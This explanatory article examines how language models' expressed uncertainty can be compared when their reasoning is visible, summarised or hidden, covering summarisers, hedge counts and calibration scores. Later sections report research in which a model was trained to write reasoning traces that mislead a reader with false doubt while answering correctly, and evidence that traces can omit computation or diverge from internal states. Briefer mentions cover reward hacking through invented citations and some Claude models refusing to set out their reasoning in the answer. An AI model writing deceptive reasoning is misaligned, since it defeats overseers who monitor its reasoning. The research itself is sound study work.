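# Comparing how language models express uncertainty when their reasoning is visible, summarised or hidden

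## Expressed uncertainty and access to a model's reasoning

A language model, which is a program that generates text, can express uncertainty in several ways. It may attach a probability to its answer, soften a claim with a hedge (a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I may be wrong"), or decline to answer. It can also express uncertainty about some claims in a reply and not others. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician without qualification and then hedges his year of birth with "I think" and "I'm not sure".

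Researchers compare the uncertainty that models express because users can use it to decide whether to check an answer. The comparison became harder once developers began to release models that generate long reasoning before they answer. Some developers publish that reasoning, some replace it with a summary, and some return only the answer. An evaluator who reads whatever each developer returns is comparing different kinds of text, so a difference between two models' results may come from what the evaluator could read rather than from the models.

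### Reasoning models, traces and answers

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer, without being prompted to. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), most such models are trained differently from earlier chat models but have no obvious difference in structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as mainstream and notes that their results on hard mathematics and science questions improve with more computing time per question.

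A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. The model typically restates the problem, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result and may abandon the approach. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The answer is written for the user and is usually far shorter than the trace.

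The two parts also come out of different training pressures, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents for the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model. For an early version, the company rewarded only a correct final answer and the proper format, with markers around the trace and around the answer. No reward touched the wording of the trace, yet partway through training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in it. For the released model DeepSeek added a reward for helpfulness and computed it from the final part alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. (A reward for harmlessness did cover both parts, and another discouraged the model from mixing languages in the trace.)

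OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of two models whose weights anyone can download, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card advises developers not to show traces to users without filtering or summarising them first. Training therefore shapes the answer for a reader, but shapes the trace much less directly. There is little reason to expect the same number of hedges in both, or a hedge to mean the same thing in each.

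### Three transparency regimes

A transparency regime determines how much of a model's reasoning outsiders can read. In the visible regime, they can read the full trace, as with DeepSeek-R1. In the summarised regime, they can read a summary, which *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) defines as an abstraction that the provider controls and that does not reproduce the trace word for word. In the opaque regime, they can read only the answer.

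Whether a model's reasoning is visible, summarised or hidden depends on the terms of access, not on the model itself. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a setting that makes the same model return either a summary of its reasoning or an empty field; no setting returns the raw trace. According to the documentation, a different model writes the summary, so a "perhaps" in it may not be Claude's own wording.

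Opaque reasoning is easy to confuse with no reasoning, since in both cases the reader sees only an answer. An evaluator can tell them apart by the number of reasoning tokens billed. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, a reply takes 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens, so the reader sees 162 tokens, about 14% of what the model generated. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar count. An evaluator needs to check the count for every request, because some Claude models skip the reasoning on easy questions at low effort settings. A batch of replies classed as opaque can therefore include some that involved no reasoning.

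Other models are designed to produce no trace. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of fully open models in which the same base model is developed into a "Think" version, which produces traces, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. A trace can also be suppressed in a model that would normally produce one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) ran the Think models with an empty reasoning section already filled in, so that they went straight to the answer. Unlike hiding a trace, which changes only what the reader sees, suppressing it changes how the model reaches its answer, and possibly the answer itself.

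### How a comparison goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to know which of two models is humbler, so she asks both to date an old letter from its contents. Model A's developer publishes reasoning traces, so she reads 3,000 words of A's working and counts 24 hedges. Model B's developer returns only answers, so she reads B's 100-word answer and finds one hedge, "probably". She concludes that A is humbler.

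But B also generated about 3,000 words of working on its developer's servers, and she cannot know how many hedges it contained. She also did not count the hedges in A's 100-word answer, the only part of A's output comparable to what she read of B. That answer states the date without hedging, so B's answer expressed more doubt. Correcting for length would not have fixed her comparison. A's 24 hedges in 3,000 words is 8 per thousand and B's one in 100 is 10 per thousand, which reverses the ranking but still compares A's working with B's answer.

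A further difficulty with her 24 hedges is that hesitation in a trace need not mean the model is still undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace at which the model had settled on its answer, then measured how often sentences before and after that point opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". Across three models and three sets of mathematics and science questions, the shares were largely similar before and after. Readers also respond differently to such passages. In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays traces as diagrams, some participants reported more doubt after they saw repeated self-checks, while most of the others reported the opposite and tied their trust to a better understanding of the reasoning.

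### Three questions a comparison may ask

"Which model expresses more uncertainty?" can mean at least three things, and the evaluator in the invented case never chose between them.

She might want to know what users actually receive from each product. In that case, the difference in the amount of text is part of what she is measuring, because only A's users get 3,000 words of working. If she cut A's trace, she would be studying a product that nobody uses.

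Seeing a model's reasoning may make users slightly more likely to accept its answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 57.3% of the answers correct when they saw the answer alone, 58.5% with a summary of the trace, and 64.5% with the full trace. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers apiece, so chance could account for the seven-point gap. A separate experiment, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), found a similar pattern. Participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. When participants held relevant information that the AI lacked, agreement rose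 from 77.3% to 81.7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that a trace full of second thoughts doesn't make readers more careful, so the number of hedges in a text is a poor measure of how much doubt users take from it.

The evaluator might instead want to know how much doubt each model expresses in the same part of its output. She then has to give the judge (the person, language model or word-matching rule that scores the text) the same part from each model. When one model's reasoning is hidden, she can compare only the answers.

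Faithfulness is how well a model's words match its intrinsic confidence. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is, based on something other than its wording, such as token probabilities, internal states or agreement among repeated samples. Yona and colleagues compare it with decisiveness, a score from 0 to 1 for how certain a piece of text sounds. A small gap between the two is faithful calibration. Calibration in the ordinary sense compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, because it is still faithful if it is sure of a false answer and sounds sure.

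Suppose the evaluator puts her question to each model another 20 times. A gives the same date every time, so its unhedged answer matches its intrinsic confidence, despite the 24 hedges in its trace. B repeats its date in only 10 of the 20 samples. Most readers take "probably" to mean well above an even chance, so B's answer still sounds too sure, even though it is more hedged than A's. A's answer is therefore the more faithful of the two. The full product delivered to A's users also contains more expressed uncertainty than B's.

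A design can therefore be fair for one question and unfair for another. If the judge reads only the answers, the same-part comparison is fair, but the product comparison leaves out text that A's users read. If the judge reads everything each developer returns, the product comparison is sound, but the same-part comparison is unfair. Measuring faithfulness under either design also requires some estimate of intrinsic confidence, because a model can give the same plain answer whether it is sure or guessing.

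Real models can also differ in how much doubt they express while being about equally faithful. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the full DeepSeek-R1 with a much smaller model trained on its traces. The full model sounded less decisive, but its intrinsic confidence was also lower. On a set of graduate-level questions, their faithfulness scores were nearly identical, at 0.769 for the full model and 0.766 for the small one.

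### Training stages and rival explanations

Even with the question settled and the view held constant, a gap between two models can have causes unrelated to the transparency regime. Several of these come from training, which usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses, which for a reasoning model include example traces. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts, and training reinforces those that score well, for instance by correctly answering a mathematics problem. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

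Not every model goes through all of these stages, or in that order. DeepSeek's early version went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Olmo 3 Instruct, which produces no reasoning traces, began fine-tuning from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that had already been trained on millions of them.

Four rival explanations need ruling out before anyone credits a gap to the regime:

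- Reasoning effort: one model may have generated far more working than the other before it answered, and the extra work itself may have changed how sure the answer sounds.
- Tuning: the models may differ in tuning intensity, meaning how much, and by which methods, their developers trained them after pretraining.
- Model family: models that share a developer, a base model or training data tend to share habits of phrasing, so five models from one family are not five independent observations.
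- The judge: whoever or whatever scores the text may respond to its length, its style or a familiar vocabulary as well as to the doubt in it.

Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama chat model with a version further trained on reasoning traces. Decisiveness on the graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both of their estimates of intrinsic confidence rose slightly, so the tuning alone had made the model sound much more doubtful. Model families also overlap in ways that aren't clear from their names. Olmo 3 Think was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from QwQ-32B, a model in Alibaba's Qwen series. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which proposes a measure of uncertainty based on hedges in traces, observes that reasoning models have no uniform vocabulary of doubt. A judge that relies on a fixed word list can therefore miss one model's habitual phrasing and catch another's.

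These explanations are especially hard to distinguish in closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether post-training makes models invent more references. Its main tests used open-weight models because closed models come without an untuned version for comparison, so the effect of post-training cannot be separated from other differences between them. Comparisons of transparency regimes have the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 and a Claude model differ in regime, but also in developer, base model and the entire training process, and probably in the amount of reasoning.

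## What the full trace, the summary and the answer each reveal

A model dating an old letter might write partway through its trace that the paper could come from the 1920s or the 1930s, then settle on 1924 a few paragraphs later. Anyone who reads the full trace sees the doubt. Someone who reads only the summary sees it if the summariser kept it, and someone who reads only the answer sees it if the model repeated it there.

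The summary and the answer each draw on the trace separately. According to Anthropic, Claude uses its own reasoning to write the answer, while a different model writes the summary, which Claude never receives. A doubt in the trace can therefore appear in the summary but not in the answer, or the reverse. The model can also be unsure without writing so in the trace.

### What four developers return

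OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send reasoning text with their current models' answers only if the user asks for it, and then only as a summary. DeepSeek sends the trace itself. The table shows the situation in late 2026, according to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* and its companion page on reading Claude's reasoning, Google's *Gemini thinking*, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

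| Developer and models | Reasoning text by default | Reasoning text on request | Who writes the summary | Reasoning-token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, up to GPT-6.2 | None | Summary | A "summarizer" that OpenAI does not identify | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | Summary | A different model from the one that reasons | Reported |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | None | Summary | Not stated | Reported |
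| DeepSeek, thinking mode | Full trace | Full trace | No summary | Readers can count the trace's tokens themselves |

The three companies that withhold the trace report its length. Anthropic measures the raw reasoning, not the summary. Google charges for the full reasoning, though it returns only the summary.

With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning by default, while Claude Opus 4.7 returns an empty field. An evaluator who runs the same code on both can therefore move from summarised to hidden reasoning without noticing. Asking the model to set out its reasoning in the answer instead may not help, because Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse.

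Asking for a summary doesn't always produce one, either. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone apparently on the company's staff acknowledges that two older models, o3 and o3-pro, sometimes leave it out, particularly when the request gives the model tools to use. An evaluator who discards replies without summaries may therefore discard tasks with tools more often than others.

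### From the trace to the summary

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning, but a passing doubt may not count as one. In the letter example, a summary might describe how the model compared the paper with samples from both decades and chose 1924. That summary would be reasonable, but it would contain no hedge.

Machine summaries of scientific papers tend to lose qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that most of the ten models they tested drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Summaries of reasoning traces may lose qualifications too, but a trace is very different from a scientific paper, and the developers' summarisers follow their own instructions.

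We don't know whether reasoning summaries lose hedges at a similar rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report no test of this in their documentation. Outsiders can't run one because they would need both the raw trace and its official summary, and none of the three companies returns the raw trace. Outsiders can summarise an open model's traces themselves, but that tests their own summariser rather than the companies'. They can still measure how much text a summary leaves out by comparing its length with the reported number of reasoning tokens.

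The summaries also vary in ways that have nothing to do with how sure the model was:

- On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, Anthropic returns the first few lines in more detail than the rest. A doubt near the start of the trace probably has a better chance of surviving than one near the end.
- OpenAI offers different levels of detail for different models. Its computer-use model supports a concise summary, for example, and o4-mini a detailed one.
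- Google returns a single final summary if the user waits for the complete response, and a series of partial summaries if the text arrives as the model generates it.
- Amazon offers Claude 4 models through its Bedrock cloud service and warns in its *Extended thinking* documentation that the summariser's prompt may change, so summaries collected in different months may not be comparable.

Not every hedge in a summary concerns the answer. OpenAI's guide shows a summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward, then adds that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The "might" is about style, and the answer states without hedging that the capital is Paris. Counting the hedges in the summary would therefore make the model look less sure than it was.

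A hedge count taken from summaries therefore depends on the model, the summariser and the settings. It can still be useful for studying what users receive, but it is weak evidence of how much doubt the trace contained.

### From the trace to the answer

More is known about what passes from the trace to the answer, because researchers can read both in open-weight models. The largest study concerns hints rather than uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. Of roughly 35,000 responses, he kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the hint's answer over the correct one. He searched the trace and the answer separately for words tied to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

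In 55.4% of these cases, only the trace contained such a word. Both texts did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5% (48 cases). A hint that appeared in the trace therefore also appeared in the answer about 37% of the time, while a hint that appeared in the answer was also in the trace 99% of the time. If the same holds for doubt, a hedge in the answer is good evidence that the trace was hedged too, but readers can infer very little about the trace from an answer without one.

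The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the trace varied widely between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The Step-3.5-Flash figure is probably somewhat too high, because 27% of that model's responses reached a length limit, which may have cut off part of the answer. Two models from the Olmo family also differed, with 58.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 88.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. An evaluator therefore can't estimate what the traces contained by applying the same correction factor to every model's answers.

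Young also read more than 60 cases closely, and some of them do involve doubt. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out from the shape of the bronchi that A was correct, noted that the supplied answer key gave C, and chose C. Its full answer was "C". On a question about catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a reason to prefer B, but the model answered D and defended it with a physiological explanation that was not in the trace. Both answers leave out the conflict, but DeepSeek-R1's also gives the reader a new reason to be confident.

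The study is only indirect evidence about expressed uncertainty, because mentioning a professor and being unsure can each occur without the other. The keywords are also a rough measure, since some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", are ordinary words with many chances to appear in a trace of several thousand tokens. Hints most often disappeared because the answer was a single letter, which left no room for a hint or a hedge, so part of the gap comes from the multiple-choice format. Evaluators who want to compare doubt in answers need to ask for answers long enough to express it.

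Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, measures doubt more directly. She had five smaller models, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, write biographies. A language model then removed the sentences about planning from each trace and labelled the remaining factual sentences as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, according to their wording. Next, the method split each biography into single facts, checked each fact against Wikipedia, and matched it to the sentences in the trace that supported it.

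Facts stated with high certainty in the trace reached the biography only a bit more often, according to Xu, than facts stated with low certainty or as speculation. Certainty in the trace also correlated somewhat with factual correctness, but only in models with 8 billion parameters or more. These results are preliminary and cover one type of task, and the paper includes no figures for them.

When a model doubts a claim in its trace, it can leave the claim out of the answer, or it can keep the claim and drop the hedge. Only the second makes the answer sound more certain than the trace. Xu's results suggest that models sometimes do the first, but they don't show how often models do the second, because she labelled the certainty of sentences in the trace but not of the matching sentences in the biography. Counting hedges in answers can't distinguish the two either, since the hedge is missing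 in both cases. To separate them, an evaluator would have to match claims as Xu did and then label the certainty of each claim in both the trace and the answer.

### Why a full trace is not a readout of belief

The full trace contains information that is lost in the summary and the answer. But the model generated the trace too, and it may not match what is happening inside the model. *Reasoning Theater*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the trace with internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer from any point in the trace. They also interrupted the models and made them answer on the spot. Finally, they gave another language model the trace so far and asked which answer the first model was leaning towards.

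On easier questions, which mostly call for recall, the probes and forced answers often revealed the final answer from the start of the trace, while the model that read only the text needed more of the trace. In one history question, the probe assigned high confidence to the correct answer before the end of the prompt, yet the reasoning model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went over the options several times. A judge would score that passage as hesitant. On harder, graduate-level questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, so the text did follow the reasoning model's progress.

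Much of the text on easy questions was also unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on the easier test and kept about 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder test they saved only 33%, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that an evaluator comparing traces on easy questions will count a lot of hesitation that has little to do with the outcome.

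Goodfire did find, however, that turning points such as "wait" were twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence was low as in those where it was high. Individual turning points did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's confidence, which fits the earlier finding of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that such words are about as frequent after a model has settled on its answer as before. An evaluator can therefore learn something about how sure the model was from the number of turning points in a whole trace, but very little from any single one.

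A trace can also leave work out altogether. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, switched off the reasoning of 13 models and asked them to answer arithmetic and multiplication problems directly. In one condition, they inserted filler between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and kept it the same for every problem so that it held no information about any of them. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy still rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. Some other models, such as GLM-5, showed no significant gain from this filler.

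The natural explanation is that some models used the extra tokens for computation that left no readable trace, but this may be incomplete. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model can't have used them to work on it. The gains were also much smaller than those from ordinary written reasoning. The experiments didn't measure doubt, but if a model can do useful arithmetic without writing it down, it can presumably weigh two answers the same way, and a trace with no hedges would then be poor evidence that the model had no doubts.

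The reverse can also happen, at least when training encourages it. In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with a reward for correct answers, minus the probability that a base model would reach the correct answer after reading the same trace. This rewarded the trained model for writing traces that misled the base model. Among other things, it learned to write that there was not enough information to answer, which lowered the base model's confidence, while still giving the right answer itself. The experiment shows that written doubt can be completely disconnected from the process that produces the answer. It doesn't show how common such doubt is, because no developer would use this reward for a product.

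The trace is still useful for comparing expressed uncertainty, which is a property of the text, but its hedges can't replace an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence.

### Trace length when the text is hidden

When the developer withholds the trace but reports its length, the length is still a clue to the model's confidence. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer traces were more likely to end in wrong answers. They ran six open reasoning models on ten sets of questions and also asked the models to state their confidence.

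Each signal's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, multiplied by 100. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. Averaged over the question sets, trace length scored within two or three points of stated confidence for every model. For OpenThinker2-32B, length averaged 72.8, ranging from 61.6 on a difficult academic test to 81.0 on trivia.

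Length and stated confidence also carried partly different information. When Devic and colleagues put the two on a common scale and added them, the sum was a better signal than either alone in 110 of 120 combinations of prompt, question set and larger model.

Harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so difficulty alone could explain why length predicts errors. To check this, the researchers sorted 10,000 mathematics questions by difficulty, as rated by another language model. Among questions of similar difficulty, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though it worked less well on the hardest questions, where the model was often wrong.

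Length seems to work largely because it stands in for words that a reader could have counted in a visible trace. The researchers looked for "forking tokens", the words at which a model's choice of what to write next is most open. Many of them are familiar hedges, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Traces with more of these words were longer, with a typical correlation above 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B, the count of one such word, usually "maybe", scored 72.4 on average, almost the same as length. (That comparison flatters the word, because the researchers picked the best one for each question set after seeing the results.)

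This suggests that the token counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide for billing might also serve as a confidence signal, but that is an extrapolation. All six models in the study derive from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Devic and colleagues caution that some of the findings may be peculiar to it. They also found that the signal becomes useful only after reasoning training, so it may depend on how a developer trained its model.

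Even if the signal carries over, it only ranks answers from the same model. A model that uses 4,000 reasoning tokens per question isn't necessarily less sure than one that uses 2,000, because the two may split text into tokens differently or run at different effort settings. OpenAI's pro mode also adds together all the work behind an answer, so its counts are hard to compare with those from standard mode. It is safer to compare answers from a single model at fixed settings and check whether the model hedges the ones that used unusually many tokens. Users don't see the token count in the answer, so it doesn't count as expressed uncertainty. It can only help evaluators check whether the doubt users do see appears in the right places.

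## Measuring expressed uncertainty

Stated probabilities, hedges and refusals can all appear in the answer, so an evaluator can measure them whether the model's reasoning is visible, summarised or hidden. But counting the hedges in the reasoning requires the full trace. Each way of expressing doubt needs its own scoring rule, and most of the usual rules are also affected by other things, especially how often the model is right.

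### Stated probabilities

An evaluator who wants a probability for every answer has to ask for one. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models and usually found the reasoning models better calibrated. They had each model choose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Some of the reasoning models rarely considered their own confidence in the trace, so the researchers forced them to include that step, which an evaluator can't do without access to the trace.

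Three scores are in common use. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total. The Brier score works on single answers instead:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

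Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both scores. AUROC, given earlier on a scale from 0 to 100, runs from 0 to 1 here. It depends only on how the answers rank, and a tie counts as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

None of these scores measures how much doubt a model expresses. Two models that attach 90% confidence to every answer express the same amount of doubt, even if one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%.

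| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Share of answers correct | 80% | 50% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ECE is the gap between 0.9 and the share of answers that are correct. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. The stronger model scores 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, and the weaker one 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41.

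The weaker model's 90% is less trustworthy, and a user would want to know that. But the two models expressed identical confidence, so an evaluator would be wrong to read the difference in ECE (0.40 against 0.10) as a difference in humility. The Brier score can even favour an overconfident model over a calibrated one. If the weaker model stated 50% every time, its ECE would fall to zero, but its Brier score would be 0.25, still worse than the overconfident stronger model's 0.17.

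One remedy is to choose questions on which the models are about equally accurate. Yoon and colleagues included two sets of factual questions for this purpose, since long reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact. On one of them, TriviaQA, an ordinary Qwen model was right 71.8% of the time and a reasoning model built on the same base was right 72.7% of the time, so a gap in calibration between the two has to come from the confidence they stated.

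The other remedy is to stratify by comparing the models separately within groups of questions where they performed alike. Suppose the two 90% models answer the same 100 questions, and the stronger model gets right every question that the weaker one does. Both are then right on 50 questions and wrong on 20, and only the stronger is right on the remaining 30. The models have the same Brier score within each of the first two groups, 0.01 where both are right and 0.81 where both are wrong. The whole difference of 0.24 in their overall scores therefore comes from the remaining 30 questions, and it reflects what the models know rather than how they express uncertainty.

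Stratifying this way leaves mostly very easy and very hard questions, so the evaluator should also report average stated confidence over the full set. That average is the most direct measure of how much doubt the model expresses in numbers, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

### AUROC with only two confidence levels

Both 90% models have the same AUROC, but AUROC has a different weakness. Yoon and colleagues noticed that some ordinary chat models beat their reasoning counterparts on AUROC in multiple-choice tests, and they traced this to the format. Such a model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and the model picked the closest option instead. A missing answer was a sign that the model had made a mistake, and lowering its confidence by ten points in those cases was enough to produce a good AUROC.

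A model can have a respectable AUROC even when its stated confidence is badly calibrated. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 95% confidence for 50 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones, and 85% for the other 35. Its AUROC is about 0.73, but its ECE is 0.315. Only 10 of the 35 answers marked 85% are right, so a user who sees that figure would not know that the answer is probably wrong.

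GLM-4, a chat model, had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart on the mathematics part of a graduate-level test (0.681 against 0.633), but a worse Brier score (0.256 against 0.216). An evaluator can detect the problem by reporting how many answers fall at each confidence level, and can avoid most of it by asking questions without answer options.

### Hedges in answers

Most users never ask for a probability, so they usually have only the answer's wording to go on. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much that wording reveals. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before anyone scored a response.

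The study tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in two versions. One version was complete, and the other did not identify its subject, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two of the authors sorted the wording of each answer into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely").

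The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but hedging was a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

That AUROC is low partly because the models rarely hedged. When a signal has only two levels, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and right answers. With the rates above, that gives 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2, or about 0.57, close to the result for the three-level scale. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, hedging 24.7% of the wrong ones would have produced an AUROC of only 0.62. Comparing the AUROC of one model's hedges with that of another model's stated probabilities would therefore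 be unfair, because probabilities can take many more values.

Removing the subject of the question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models either asked what the user meant or answered much as they did when the question was complete.

The 75.3% figure probably overstates how often wrong answers showed no doubt. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" in the same category, "qualified", as plain statements, though most readers would take it as a hedge. The raters also agreed poorly on this scale at first, and agreed completely only after rereading the definitions and scoring the column again. The models were told to answer concisely and ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figure may not apply to longer answers or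 to models that reason at length.

### Hedges in reasoning traces

A hedge in an answer is meant for the reader, whereas a doubt in a reasoning trace, such as "wait, is that right?", may be part of how the model solves the problem. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so a doubt it has written down can influence everything after it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this epistemic verbalization in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*.

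To test whether the words matter, they collected failed solutions to mathematics problems from two Qwen models that rarely question their own work. They cut each solution short and let the model continue, either directly or after an inserted phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With the phrase, about 15% of the failed attempts reached the right answer, even though it gave no clue about what had gone wrong. Without it, almost none of the solutions cut off 90% of the way through did.

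The researchers had inserted that doubt themselves, so it couldn't have reflected the model's confidence, but it still helped. The opposite experiment also suggests that expressing doubt is useful. The team retrained a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written without any expression of doubt. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, but four other models also got worse.

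Most doubts expressed in reasoning traces are unfounded. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where a reasoning model questioned an earlier step although no error had surfaced. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found that the reasoning was wrong in only 24.4% of them on average. Checking sound work uses only a few tokens, and catching a hidden mistake can save the answer, so frequent self-checks can be worthwhile even when an error is unlikely. An evaluator who counts every self-check as an expression of uncertainty will therefore overestimate how uncertain the model was.

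She can reduce the problem by counting the two kinds of phrase separately. The *SELFDOUBT* measure does this with a hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = h / (v + 1)

In this formula, h is the number of hedges in the trace and v is the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me verify". Adding 1 avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and eleven checks scores 0.5. The second scores lower on the theory that the model acted on its doubts instead of leaving them open. To build each model's word lists, *SELFDOUBT* collects phrases of one to three words that occur in at least 9 of 90 traces from that model, and sorts them by whether their meaning is closer to hedging or to checking.

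Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, 1,384 of 5,455 traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a correct answer. For traces with hedges, *SELFDOUBT* combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence.

The transparency regime affects the ratio but has little effect on stated confidence. Four of the seven models gave full traces and three gave only summaries. The ratio's AUROC averaged 0.767 on full traces and 0.729 on summaries, compared with 0.748 and 0.742 respectively for stated confidence. The groups contain different models, so the regime may not be the whole cause, but the pattern is expected because a model states its confidence as part of its answer, which the summariser does not change.

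Summaries also differ widely in how often they include hedges. Among the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, 53.3% had no hedges, against 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the four models with full traces, the share without hedges ranged from 4.3% to 30.2%. The companies' summarisers and the separate word list for each model could produce much of the gap between Claude and Gemini, so these figures do not establish that Claude is less uncertain.

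The ratio is designed to predict mistakes, so it is a poor measure of expressed uncertainty by itself. Two traces with six hedges each can have different ratios because one contains more checks. To compare expressed uncertainty, the evaluator should report hedges (h) and checks (v) separately, each per thousand words.

### Declining to answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how often models decline to answer. Its test asks difficult factual questions that models must answer without tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the test, argues that many evaluations reward guessing, because a guess may earn a point but admitting ignorance never does. The test's main score therefore subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero.

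The company also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

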